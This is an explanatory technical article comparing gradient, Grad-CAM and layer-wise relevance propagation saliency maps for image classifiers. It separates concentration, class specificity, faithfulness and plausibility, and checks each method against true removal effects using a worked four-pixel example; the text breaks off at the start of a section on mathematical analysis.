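# Gradient, Grad-CAM and LRP saliency maps: how specific they are and whether they show what drives an image classifier

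## What a saliency map claims, and what can be asked of it

A saliency map, or attribution map, gives each pixel or small region of an image a number for its importance to a classifier's score for one class. People usually view the map as a heatmap, with bright colours over the parts that supposedly mattered. Three well-known ways to compute one are the input gradient, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), all of which work on an already trained network. Developers and doctors use such maps to judge whether a classifier relied on the object in the picture or on something that tended to appear beside it.

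### From pixels to class scores

A colour image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, the kind Grad-CAM was made for, the basic operation is convolution. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. This produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. That pattern may be an edge in early layers and something closer to an ear in later ones. Each layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, and the next layer applies its own filters to those. Between layers, the ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets every negative number to zero. The maps also shrink. By a late layer, an image 224 pixels wide may have become a grid of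 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to a patch 16 pixels across.

Many networks then apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by the average of its cells. The last layer takes a weighted sum of these averages for every class. That sum, the raw score, is the logit. Finally the softmax turns all the logits $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

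All softmax probabilities share the same denominator, so the probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" fell. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which brought gradient maps to large image classifiers, used raw class scores instead of probabilities.

### The claim

Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the class score. This goal is unclear without a definition of "influence".

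A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and there are infinitely many ways to divide the network's single score among them so that the shares add up correctly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* and say that people generally rely on a causal intuition instead, that removing an important part should make the score drop sharply. The gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to a pixel, and Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, show how much this can differ from the effect of removing it. If the classifier is linear, meaning that its score is a weighted sum of pixels, the gradient is the same for every image and can hardly reveal what mattered in a particular one. They conclude that the meaning of an explanation depends largely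 on what it means to vary the input. A claim that certain pixels mattered is therefore incomplete unless it comes with a stated comparison.

### Four properties, one photo

A classifier might give "dog" as its top answer for a photo of a dog beside a cat on a lawn, with a fence and some sky behind them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM with a similar photo, of a boxer and a tiger cat.

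*Concentration* is how small a part of the photo holds most of the map's total value. A map is concentrated if nearly all of its value is on the dog's muzzle, and dispersed if the value is spread across the frame. Measuring concentration requires only the map.

*Class specificity* is how much the map changes, and moves to the right animal, when it is computed for "cat" instead. Selvaraju and colleagues call a map that does this class-discriminative. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) add in *CASE* that maps for unrelated labels, such as airplane and barbell, should differ more than maps for similar ones, such as terrier and poodle.

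*Causal faithfulness* is agreement between the importance a map assigns to a region and the change in the model's output when someone alters that region. *Plausibility* is agreement between the map and what people think is important. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which concerns NLP models, makes much the same distinction and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

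Now suppose the training photos nearly always showed dogs and cats on grass, so that the lawn raises both animals' scores and the animals themselves hardly count. Here are five maps one might get for "dog":

| Map for "dog" | Map for "cat" | Concentrated | Class-specific | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight patch on the dog's face | Tight patch on the cat's face | yes | yes | no | yes |
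| One bright dot in the sky | The same dot | yes | no | no | no |
| Wide halo of fence and sky around the dog | Wide halo of fence and sky around the cat | no | yes | no | doubtful |
| The whole lawn | The whole lawn | no | no | yes | no |
| Even wash over both animals | The same wash | no | no | no | yes, at a glance |

The tight patch on the dog's face is the map most likely to mislead, because it looks convincing but doesn't show what the model uses. The lawn map is broad and doesn't change when the class does, which would normally count against it, yet it is the only faithful map of the five. A map that stays the same across classes is therefore not enough by itself to show that the method is at fault, since the network may be using the same region for both classes.

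These combinations also occur in real experiments. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the feature maps differently, on 200 test images of hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps closely followed the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and slightly more. When the experimenters kept only the Grad-CAM++ region of each image, the model's confidence fell by 97.40% on average, and they concluded that the sharper maps were less faithful. The test is somewhat biased, though, because keeping less of an image tends to lower confidence whichever map is used to select the region. Wang and colleagues note that scores of this type favour maps that mark large areas.

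Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) separate localization from faithfulness more cleanly in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained ResNet-50 to tell three types of brain tumour apart in MRI slices, once in the ordinary way and once with an extra training term that rewards Grad-CAM maps that move with the image when it is flipped or cropped. With the extra term, the share of the map's value inside the radiologists' tumour outlines rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Of three masking scores for faithfulness, one improved (0.73 to 0.78), one got worse (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and one stayed at 0.57. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, and results varied across subsets of patients by about as much as the two models differed, so it supports little more than "no clear gain in faithfulness". Akter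 and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that, in this dataset, one can predict the tumour type from parts of the slices that contain no tumour.

A faithful map can also be useless to the person reading it. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, point out that if a medical model relies on a confounder, a faithful map will mark the confounder, which tells the clinician little about the disease. (It tells the developer a great deal.)

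### Three meanings of "specificity"

People use "specificity" to mean three unrelated things. Some mean that a map covers a small area. Others, including Williamson and colleagues, mean that the map depends on the class. In medicine, specificity is the true-negative rate, the share of patients without the disease whom the test correctly clears. A classifier that clears 90 of 100 healthy patients has a specificity of 90%, but that figure doesn't measure anything about its heatmaps.

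Computing the medical figure over pixels, as the share of healthy pixels that a map leaves unmarked, makes the problem worse. In the mammograms of *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), the median lesion covers 1.3% of the breast. With a target that small, a blank map scores 100%, and a map that marks a random 5% of the breast scores about 95%. It is safest to call the first meaning "concentration" and the second "class specificity", and to use "specificity" alone only for the statistical measure.

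### Why looking does not settle it

Checking by eye whether a heatmap makes sense tests only its plausibility. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from common saliency methods with the output of an edge detector, which marks abrupt changes of brightness or colour. The edge detector uses no classifier or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the maps. It can produce a plausible heatmap of a dog just by tracing the dog's outline.

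Disagreement between maps is no easier to judge by eye. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a photo of a dog with a book, which an older network, VGG-16, labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient map marks the dog and some areas around the book, while the Grad-CAM map marks only the area of the book. Grad-CAM may have failed, or the network may have used that part of the photo, and there is no known correct answer to check the map against.

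A saliency map can highlight a plausible region that lowers the classifier's score for the class. Fong and Vedaldi took a heatmap, produced by a method other than their own, that marked the back bumper of a truck. When they masked the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

A model's accurate predictions are not enough to validate its saliency map. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained models on top of several existing vision networks to predict how authentic people would find an image. Models that predicted about equally well produced maps that generally agreed only weakly. Some of that disagreement may come from the mapping methods, but either way, accuracy did not determine a single set of important pixels.

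### The question as an intervention

What does bear on causal faithfulness is to change the image and watch the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) already did this by covering parts of a photo. To state it exactly, let $x$ be the image, $S$ a set of pixels and $b$ a fill, and write $x_{S \leftarrow b}$ for the image with the pixels in $S$ replaced by $b$ and all the others left as they were. If $f_c$ is the model's output for class $c$, the effect of the region is

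$$\Delta_c(S, b) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{S \leftarrow b})$$

A positive value means the region supported the class relative to that fill, and a negative value means it counted against the class, as the truck's bumper did. A map is causally faithful to the extent that the regions it ranks high are the ones with large effects.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, find that this idea of removal underlies 26 explanation methods. They trace it to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all respects but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that one. Covering the dog in a photo with a grey square doesn't meet this condition, because it removes the dog and also adds a square, which the network may never have been shown before. Wang and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell which of the two changes moved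 the score.

The definition also leaves several things for the experimenter to choose.

The result of a removal test depends on how large a region is removed. Wang and colleagues observe that removing one or two pixels from a dog barely changes the prediction, which may fail only when the head and body are removed. But removing the whole dog at once doesn't show whether the ears mattered more than the tail.

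Deleting part of an image means replacing it with something, and Fong and Vedaldi consider a constant colour, random noise and blur. When they had a program search an image of a pole for the smallest constant-colour deletion that would sharply lower the classifier's score, it drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky and left the pole intact. Poolpol and colleagues found that the fill can decide whether a map appears to work. They deleted patches of breast MRI scans in the order given by Grad-CAM and averaged the model's confidence along the way, so a lower score is better. With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order 0.355, which is nearly the same. When they instead left the patches out of the network's computation, which their vision transformer allows, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512.

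Covert and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for averaging over fills that are likely given the rest of the image, the only approach they find consistent with the axioms of probability. This avoids grey squares, but when the rest of the image is a lawn and a cat, a likely fill for a dog-shaped gap might be another dog. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* takes a more practical approach. It fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, does the same to up to five regions of identical shape elsewhere in the breast, and subtracts their average effect from the lesion's. For the dog photo, this would mean also painting over dog-shaped pieces of the fence.

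**Logit or probability?** Suppose the logits are 6 for "dog" and 5 for "cat", and no other class matters. The probability of "dog" is 73%. If covering the cat lowers the "cat" logit to 2 and leaves the "dog" logit at 6, the probability of "dog" rises to 98%. The cat therefore had no effect on the "dog" logit but a large negative effect on the probability of "dog".

A saliency map can be computed for the predicted class or the true class. A map for the predicted class shows what drove the model's answer, while a map for the true class shows what evidence the model had for the correct one. The two classes are the same when the prediction is correct, but the classifier of Poolpol and colleagues was right on only 57% of its test scans, so the choice matters for the other 43%.

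Testing one region at a time can miss regions that matter together. If a network can recognize a dog from either its head or its body, covering just one barely changes the score, so single-region tests would rate both as unimportant. Yet covering both makes the score collapse. One remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, which averages a region's effect over all the combinations of other regions that could be present or absent. Fong and Vedaldi instead distinguish two searches, one for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse and one for the smallest region that keeps the score high on its own. For this dog, the first search must return the head and body, while the second can return the head alone, and both answers are correct.

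## How the gradient, Grad-CAM and LRP produce a map

A removal test needs a new run of the network for every region, and testing regions in combination takes many more runs. The input gradient, Grad-CAM and LRP need less computation because they work backward. Each runs the image through the network once, takes the score of one class, and sends a quantity back from that score towards the pixels. They differ in what they send back, and Grad-CAM stops at a late layer instead of continuing to the pixels. A network with four input pixels is small enough to work through by hand, and each map can be compared with the actual effect of removing a pixel.

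### A network with four pixels

The image is a row of four grey values, $x = (3, 1, 0, 2)$, with 0 for black. Two filters, each two pixels wide, move along it two pixels at a time, covering pixels 1 and 2, then pixels 3 and 4. One filter, with weights $(1, -1)$, subtracts the right pixel from the left, and the other, with weights $(1, 1)$, adds the two pixels. After the ReLU, average pooling reduces each feature map to one number, and a weighted sum of the two numbers gives the class score. The network has no biases, the constants that most real layers add to their weighted sums.

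| Filter | Pixels 1 and 2 | Pixels 3 and 4 | Average | Class weight | Adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2 | −2, which the ReLU turns into 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The score is 5. Setting pixels 1 to 4 to zero one at a time gives scores of 1.5, 5.5, 5 and 4, so the drops are $(3.5, -0.5, 0, 1)$. Pixel 2 lowers the score because it subtracts more through the difference filter, which has the larger class weight, than it adds through the sum filter. Pixel 3 is already black, so setting it to zero changes nothing.

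### The gradient map

In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly the pixel affects the score. A deep network isn't linear, but very close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it. Simonyan and colleagues use the weights of that local approximation, which are the derivatives of the class logit:

$$S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

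A large derivative marks a pixel that needs only a small change to move the score a lot.

Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes the weight updates during training, finds all these derivatives together. It starts at the logit and goes back one layer at a time. At a convolution it multiplies by the filter weights. At a ReLU it passes the signal on where the input was positive and blocks it everywhere else. At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, it sends the signal to the position of that largest value. Simonyan and colleagues then take absolute values and keep the largest of the three colour channels:

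$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{r,g,b\}} |w_{ijk}|$$

The map has one value per pixel, so it is as fine as the image, and it costs a single backward pass. (For the maps in their paper, they averaged over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photo.)

In the four-pixel network, pooling halves the class weights, so the derivative of the class score is 1 with respect to each cell of the difference map and 0.5 with respect to each cell of the sum map. The gradient is therefore $1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ for pixel 1 and $1 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 1 = -0.5$ for pixel 2. The ReLU blocks the gradient through the second cell of the difference map, so pixels 3 and 4 each get only the 0.5 from the sum filter. The signed gradient is $(1.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and the absolute gradient is $(1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$.

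Taking the absolute value hides that pixel 2 works against the class. Keeping the sign would only partly solve this. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out that the gradient gives a direction in colour space in which the score rises or falls, and doesn't directly indicate whether a region is evidence for or against the class. Pixel 3, for example, has a positive gradient because brightening it would raise the score, but it is black and contributes nothing.

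Multiplying the gradient by the image fixes this problem. Input×gradient gives $(4.5, -0.5, 0, 1)$, which keeps the sign and turns an effect per unit of brightness into something like a total contribution. The values also add up to the score of 5, although they generally wouldn't if the network had biases. However, a pixel with the value zero always gets zero, and which colour counts as zero depends on how the programmer prepared the image. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a guide to implementing LRP, includes code that sets the average colour of the training photos to zero before the image enters VGG-16. Input×gradient would then give zero to any pixel of that average grey, and a black pixel could get a large value.

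**Noise.** The gradient can change abruptly between two nearly identical images, because a tiny change is enough to switch some ReLUs on or off. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much more quickly than the score itself. SmoothGrad deals with this by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their gradients:

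$$\nabla_{\text{smooth}} f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

A little noise doesn't change the gradient in the four-pixel example, because every filter output is at least 2 away from zero, where the ReLU switches.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path instead. The path usually runs straight from a baseline image $\tilde{x}$, such as a black one, to the actual image:

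$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \left[\nabla f\big(\tilde{x} + t(x - \tilde{x})\big)\right]_i dt$$

The values add up to the difference between the two images' scores. With a black baseline, the example again gives $(4.5, -0.5, 0, 1)$, because dimming all four pixels in proportion never switches a filter on or off. With a uniform grey baseline of 1, which itself scores 2, the map becomes $(3, 0, -0.5, 0.5)$. Pixel 2 gets zero because it has the same value as the baseline, and pixel 3 counts against the class because it is darker than grey. Neither map is wrong, since the first measures the effect of the presence of light and the second measures the effect of departures from grey.

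### CAM and Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops at the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. It grew out of an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, which relies on a rearrangement of the score. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of cells and $w^c_k$ the class weight, then a network that ends in global average pooling computes

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k}_{\text{CAM}}$$

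The inner sum on the right gives a value for each cell, and the score is the average of these values. For the four pixels, the CAM is $2 \times (2, 0) + 1 \times (4, 2) = (8, 2)$, so the score is 5.

CAM only works on networks with this kind of ending, and many networks end differently. Rebuilding and retraining them can make them less accurate. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, VGG-16's top answer was wrong for 30.38% of the images before such a change and for 33.40% after it. Grad-CAM doesn't change the network and instead estimates the weights from gradients. It has four steps.

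1. Run the image through the network and store the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Backpropagate from the class logit as far as that layer.
3. Average the gradient over all cells of each feature map, which gives the map's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Add up the feature maps with these weights, set negative totals to zero, and enlarge the result to the size of the image:

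$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

In the example the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the two cells get $1 \times (2,0) + 0.5 \times (4,2) = (4, 1)$. This is half the CAM, but the factor of two makes no difference once a program scales the heatmap's colours. Copying each cell onto the two pixels beneath it gives $(4, 4, 1, 1)$.

Step 3 loses nothing here because the gradient is the same in both cells of a map. In a network with several dense layers after the last convolution, the gradient varies from cell to cell. If a feature map raises the class score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, its average gradient is zero and the whole map drops out of the sum. Later methods mostly replace this step. LayerCAM uses the positive gradients at individual positions, Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting score as the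 weight, and Ablation-CAM measures the effect of removing a feature map (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*). Finer-CAM instead explains why one class scores higher than a similar one.

Selvaraju and colleagues expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best balance for Grad-CAM, because these layers respond to object parts and still retain information about position, which the dense layers after them lose. In residual networks (ResNets), they found that maps from shallower layers were much worse at separating one class from another. But maps from late layers are coarse. For an image 224 pixels wide, VGG-16 gives a 14 by 14 grid and ResNet-50 gives a 7 by 7 grid, in which each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide.

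Enlarging such a grid adds no information but makes the map look more detailed than it is. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells. A common version turns the cell values 4 and 1 into the pixel values $(4, 3.25, 1.75, 1)$. Pixel 3, which is black, now has a higher value than pixel 4 only because it is closer to the bright cell.

The final ReLU removes evidence against the class by setting negative cells to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the photo, and found that maps without the ReLU sometimes marked more than the right object. Suppose the four-pixel network also has a second class, with the weights −3 and 1. The two cells would get −1 and 1, and Grad-CAM would show 0 and 1. A viewer couldn't tell that the left half of the image lowers this class's score, because a region with no effect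 on the score would also show 0.

Grad-CAM requires one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues recover fine detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that also blocks negative signals during the backward pass. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, shows a cat's stripes and ears. The fine texture comes from guided backpropagation, and Grad-CAM only determines where it remains visible.

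### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP sends back the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the class score as the "relevance" of the output neuron, divide it among the neurons of the layer below, divide each of those amounts again, and continue down to the pixels. The total must stay the same from layer to layer:

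$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

This is the conservation principle. A positive value at a pixel represents evidence for the class, and a negative value represents evidence against it.

Conservation alone allows too many ways to divide a score among the inputs, as Bach and colleagues show with a linear classifier. One could divide its score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The total would be right, but every input would get the same sign as the score, so no input could count against the class. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures can meet, and the LRP rule makes it a definite method.

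**The basic rule.** LRP-0 gives each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed to the neuron above. That contribution is $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$, the activation of the lower neuron times the weight between the two, so

$$R_j = \sum_k R_k \cdot \frac{z_{jk}}{z_{1k} + z_{2k} + \dots}$$

In the example, LRP divides the score of 5 into 2 for the difference filter and 3 for the sum filter. It passes these amounts back through the pooling layer to the cells in proportion to their values, so the difference map gets $(2, 0)$ and the sum map $(2, 1)$. It then divides each cell's relevance among the pixels. The first cell of the difference map is 2 because pixel 1 contributed 3 and pixel 2 contributed −1, so its relevance of 2 divides into 3 and −1. The first cell of the sum map had contributions of 3 and 1, so its relevance of 2 divides into 1.5 and 0.5. Pixel 4 gets all the relevance of the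 sum map's second cell, which is 1. The pixel totals give the map $(4.5, -0.5, 0, 1)$, the same as input×gradient. Wang and colleagues report that this equivalence holds generally, up to a scaling factor, for LRP-0 and for LRP-ε without its stabilizer.

The trouble with LRP-0 is the denominator. If a neuron receives +100 and −99, its sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 divides into +100 and −99. Most other rules exist to prevent this. Montavon's guide covers three of them with one formula:

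$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{j'k})} R_k$$

LRP-0 leaves the weights unchanged, $\rho(w) = w$, and sets $\epsilon = 0$. LRP-ε adds a positive $\epsilon$ to the denominator (or subtracts it where the sum is negative), which shrinks all shares, most of all where the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. LRP-γ uses $\rho(w) = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$, so positive contributions count for more. As $\gamma$ grows, negative contributions matter less, and in the limit the rule becomes LRP-z+, which divides relevance among the positive contributions only.

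The αβ rule handles the two signs separately. With $+$ and $-$ for the positive and negative parts of $z_{jk}$,

$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+} + \beta \frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Samek, Binder and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. Some later work, such as *EVO-LRP* (2025), writes a minus sign in front of $\beta$ and requires $\alpha - \beta = 1$, so the same setting becomes $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the rule is LRP-z+. (One more trap in the names: *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls LRP-0 the "z-rule", without the plus.)

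Here are the maps that result from changing the rule only at the last step, from the filters to the pixels, and keeping LRP-0 above it:

| Rule at the pixel step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 3.2 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 4.23 | −0.23 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
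| LRP-z+ | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = −1 | 7 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Pixel 2 switches from evidence against the class to evidence for it when $\gamma$ passes two thirds. The network and the image are the same in every row, so the pixel's sign depends on the user's choice of $\gamma$.

Two of the totals also do not equal the score. In the $\epsilon$ rule, the stabilizer absorbs 1.4 of the relevance, and Bach and colleagues note that a very large $\epsilon$ would absorb all of it. Biases also absorb relevance. If a neuron's sum is 4, with 3 from its inputs and 1 from its bias, a quarter of its relevance stays with the bias unless the programmer redistributes it.

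Bach and colleagues introduced the αβ rule as a stabilizer that doesn't leak relevance, but this requires both positive and negative contributions. The sum filter has only positive contributions, so its negative fraction is zero divided by zero. If we count that as zero, the filter passes on twice the relevance it received. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports a similar problem in practice, where the rule was quite unstable with nonzero $\beta$ when inputs or weights contained many zeros.

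### LRP in a real network

An LRP rule needs only the relevance of the layer above, so different layers can use different rules. For VGG-16, Montavon uses LRP-0 in the top layers, LRP-ε in the middle layers, and LRP-γ with $\gamma = 0.25$ in the lower layers. The software library Zennit offers a ready-made combination of rules, called a composite, named EpsilonGammaBox. For classifiers of tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses LRP-ε in the dense layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers.

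*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that composites have proved more faithful in experiments than any single rule. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says a drawback is that users have to adjust the settings or mix the rules to suit each dataset. Both points seem right, and they mean that a result for "LRP" is hard to interpret without knowing which rules produced it.

The pixels need a rule of their own, because after the usual preparation they can be negative, unlike activations that have passed a ReLU. Montavon uses the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule, the "box" in Zennit's name, which divides relevance in proportion to

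$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$$

where $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest values the pixel can take. This compares each pixel with the value that would have hurt the neuron most. If the pixels of the example can range from 0 to 3, the map becomes $(2.7, 1.3, 0, 1)$. Pixel 2 gets 1.3 because it subtracts only 1 when it could have subtracted 3. So a positive value under this rule can mean "not as bad as possible", which is rather different from "removing this would lower the score".

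Montavon used his full set of LRP rules to explain why VGG-16 labelled a street photo "castle", with a logit of 11.0. In the map, the castle's outline had positive relevance, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left had negative relevance. For each pixel, he added the relevance of the three colour channels, whereas Simonyan and colleagues keep only the largest channel value.

LRP implementations also differ in how they handle pooling and normalization layers. Montavon treats max pooling as average pooling in the backward pass, which spreads relevance over the whole window, while Samek, Binder and colleagues send it to the position of the maximum. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each feature map, using statistics from training and two learned numbers. After training this is a linear operation, so it can be merged into the neighbouring convolution by adjusting that layer's weights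 and bias. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested LRP with and without this merging. Merging leaves the class score unchanged but can change the map. If the learned scale is negative, a contribution that was positive before normalization is negative after it, so LRP-z+ keeps different pixels depending on whether it applies its sign test before or after normalization.

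All of this makes LRP harder to program than the gradient, but not slow. In the 2020 review, Samek and colleagues produced 204 LRP maps per second for VGG-16, against 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for covering patches one at a time. For ResNet-50 the figures were 189, 8.7 and 4.0. Integrated gradients was slower than LRP because it averaged over 25 evaluations per image. One LRP map took about three times as long as a forward pass.

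### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers then mix the tokens using weights that the network computes separately for each image. The gradient map can be computed as before, since it only requires a differentiable network.

In a vision transformer, Grad-CAM needs a substitute for the feature maps of a convolutional network. For an image 224 pixels wide, one can arrange the 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. Each token is a list of numbers, and the numbers at the same position in every list can serve as one feature map. But many vision transformers compute the class scores from a single extra token, the class token. In these models, the patch tokens have no influence on the scores after the last layer and their gradients there are zero, so Grad-CAM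 has to use an earlier point. A token's place in the grid is also a less reliable guide to where its information comes from than a position in a convolutional feature map. Eshghi and colleagues stress that convolution is local while attention connects distant parts of the image. A token from one corner may therefore hold information about the opposite corner.

LRP needs the most adaptation to handle attention. Its rules divide relevance across weighted sums with fixed weights, but in attention both the weights and the values they multiply depend on the image, so a rule must also specify how to split relevance between them. Rules that work well for one kind of network may not work as well for another. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), LRP-ε has worked well for language, whereas the αβ and γ rules suit the convolutional layers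 of image models better.

### The maps against the true drops

For the four pixels, the maps and the effect of removing each pixel alone are as follows:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when the pixel is set to zero | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute gradient | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input×gradient and LRP-0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
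| LRP-z+ | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The absolute gradient is largest for the most important pixel and the same for the other three, although one of them lowers the score, one does nothing and one raises it. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in a pixel's brightness, so it doesn't account for how bright the pixel is. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, which hides the difference between raising and lowering the score.

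LRP-0 and input×gradient give the correct values for three pixels, but their value for pixel 1 is 1 too high. Both methods treat the network as if it stayed linear while a pixel is reduced to zero. If it did, removing pixel 1 would lower the difference filter's output by 3, from 2 to −1. But the ReLU stops the output at zero, so it falls by only 2.

Grad-CAM has the most conspicuous error. It gives pixels 1 and 2 the highest value in the image, even though removing pixel 2 would raise the score. This happens because the two pixels share a grid cell, the cell as a whole supports the class, and enlarging the map copies the cell's value onto both pixels. Blanking pixels 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 4, and blanking pixels 3 and 4 together lowers it by 1, which are exactly the values Grad-CAM computed for the two cells. Grad-CAM was therefore right about the regions, and the error comes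 from reading the enlarged map pixel by pixel.

LRP-z+ gives pixel 2 a positive value for a different reason. The pixel subtracts 1 from the score through the difference filter and adds 0.5 through the sum filter. LRP-z+ discards the negative contribution and keeps the 0.5. Removing pixel 2 does lower the score by 0.5 if pixel 1 is already gone, because the difference filter then gives zero with or without pixel 2. The rule is exactly right for pixel 1, since it assigns that pixel all of the difference filter's relevance and the filter gives zero without it.

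The four drops add up to 4 and the score is 5, so no map that adds up to the score could have matched all four. When pixels interact, as pixels 1 and 2 do here, a method generally can't both divide up the score and report each pixel's individual effect.

These results don't rank the methods, because a toy network can be built to favour any of them. If the first two pixels are swapped, so that the image is $(1, 3, 0, 2)$, the score becomes 3, and LRP-0 and LRP-z+ give the same map, $(0.5, 1.5, 0, 1)$. The true drops are $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 1)$. LRP-z+ no longer has a sign wrong, but it also no longer matches the true drop for the brightest pixel. Both rules now overstate that drop by a factor of three.

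## What mathematical analysis and weight randomization show

The results for the four-pixel network depend on its weights. Other properties of the maps follow from the formulas alone and hold for networks of any size. These properties show which changes to a model must change its map and which can leave the map unchanged. A cruder way to find out is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and recompute the map.

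### What the gradient misses

A gradient map is the derivative of the logit, so it depends on the model, but it can still poorly predict the effect of removing a pixel.

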